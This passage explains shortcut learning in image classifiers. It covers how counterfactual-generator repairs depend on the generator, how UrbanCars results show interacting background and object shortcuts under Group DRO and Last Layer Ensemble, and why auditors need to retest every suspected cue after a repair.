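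The method's results depend as much on the generator as on the teacher. With an older generator called ACE, the method made no difference on the squares or the tissue pictures, and with another, DiME, accuracy on the tissue pictures fell to 48.4 per cent. Some generators fail to find a change that flips the network's answer, or tend to change small areas. If the generated pictures never show a different background, the network may still rely on the background.

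Delzer and Bender (2026) compared several repairs when data were scarce and the shortcut was strong. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, and the method that generates counterexamples gave the most consistent improvement. Both researchers had worked on that method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### Several shortcuts in one model

Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to study how models behave when they have more than one shortcut. The model must tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the type of car in 95 per cent of the training pictures, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

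A normally trained network classified 97.6 per cent of pictures correctly when they had the same mix of cues as in training. Accuracy fell to 82.3 per cent when only the background was misleading and to 86.4 per cent when only the object was. When both were misleading, it fell to 28.4 per cent, well below the accuracy expected from guessing. An auditor who changed one cue at a time would seriously underestimate the problem, because the other cue would still support the right answer.

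Reducing networks' reliance on one shortcut often increased their reliance on the other. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy networks lost when the cues were misleading. Group DRO, the method in the middle rows, trains the network to do well on the group where it performs worst, and requires labels for the cues that define the groups.

| Training | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
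|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, labels for both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

One likely reason is that the object still matches the car in 95 per cent of the training pictures with a misleading background. Giving these pictures more weight in training teaches the network to ignore the background but reinforces its use of the object. The repairs with labels for one cue reduced the loss when both cues were misleading, but only from about 69 points to about 55.

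Repairs that guess the groups from an early network's behaviour had the same problem. After one round of training, 82.6 per cent of the network's answers matched the background and 60.6 per cent matched the object. After two rounds, both figures were about 71 per cent. One such repair, EIIL, reduced reliance on the background and increased reliance on the object when it used the network from the first round. It did the opposite when it used the network from the second round.

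The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Training on pictures with swapped backgrounds increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, but this was measured on 50 carton pictures, so the increase amounts to only three pictures. Last Layer Ensemble, the researchers' own method, trains a separate output layer for each kind of edit and combines the layers' predictions. It reduced reliance on every shortcut they measured, but developers have to know which kinds of shortcut to edit.

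Shortcuts may also interact in less predictable ways. *MiMu* (2025), which introduces a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers, suggests that adding a weak shortcut can make a model rely less on a strong one. It leaves the effect of such combinations an open question.

A model may therefore still rely on other shortcuts after an auditor has confirmed and repaired one. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that tests for known shortcuts cannot show whether a model uses features that matter for the task. More training data of the same kind would not show this either. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), shortcuts are in general impossible to identify without extra information, because two causal explanations can fit the same data but imply that different features will stay reliable.

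In the invented audit, a repair might reduce the number of watermarked pictures called "carton" from 180 to 4, but the network could still rely on other cues. Anders and colleagues found a second watermark in ImageNet's carton pictures, in Latin letters in the bottom right corner, which a test with Chinese characters in the middle might not detect. After the repair, the auditor should repeat the tests for every other suspected cue, separately and in combination, because the repair may have made one of them more important.
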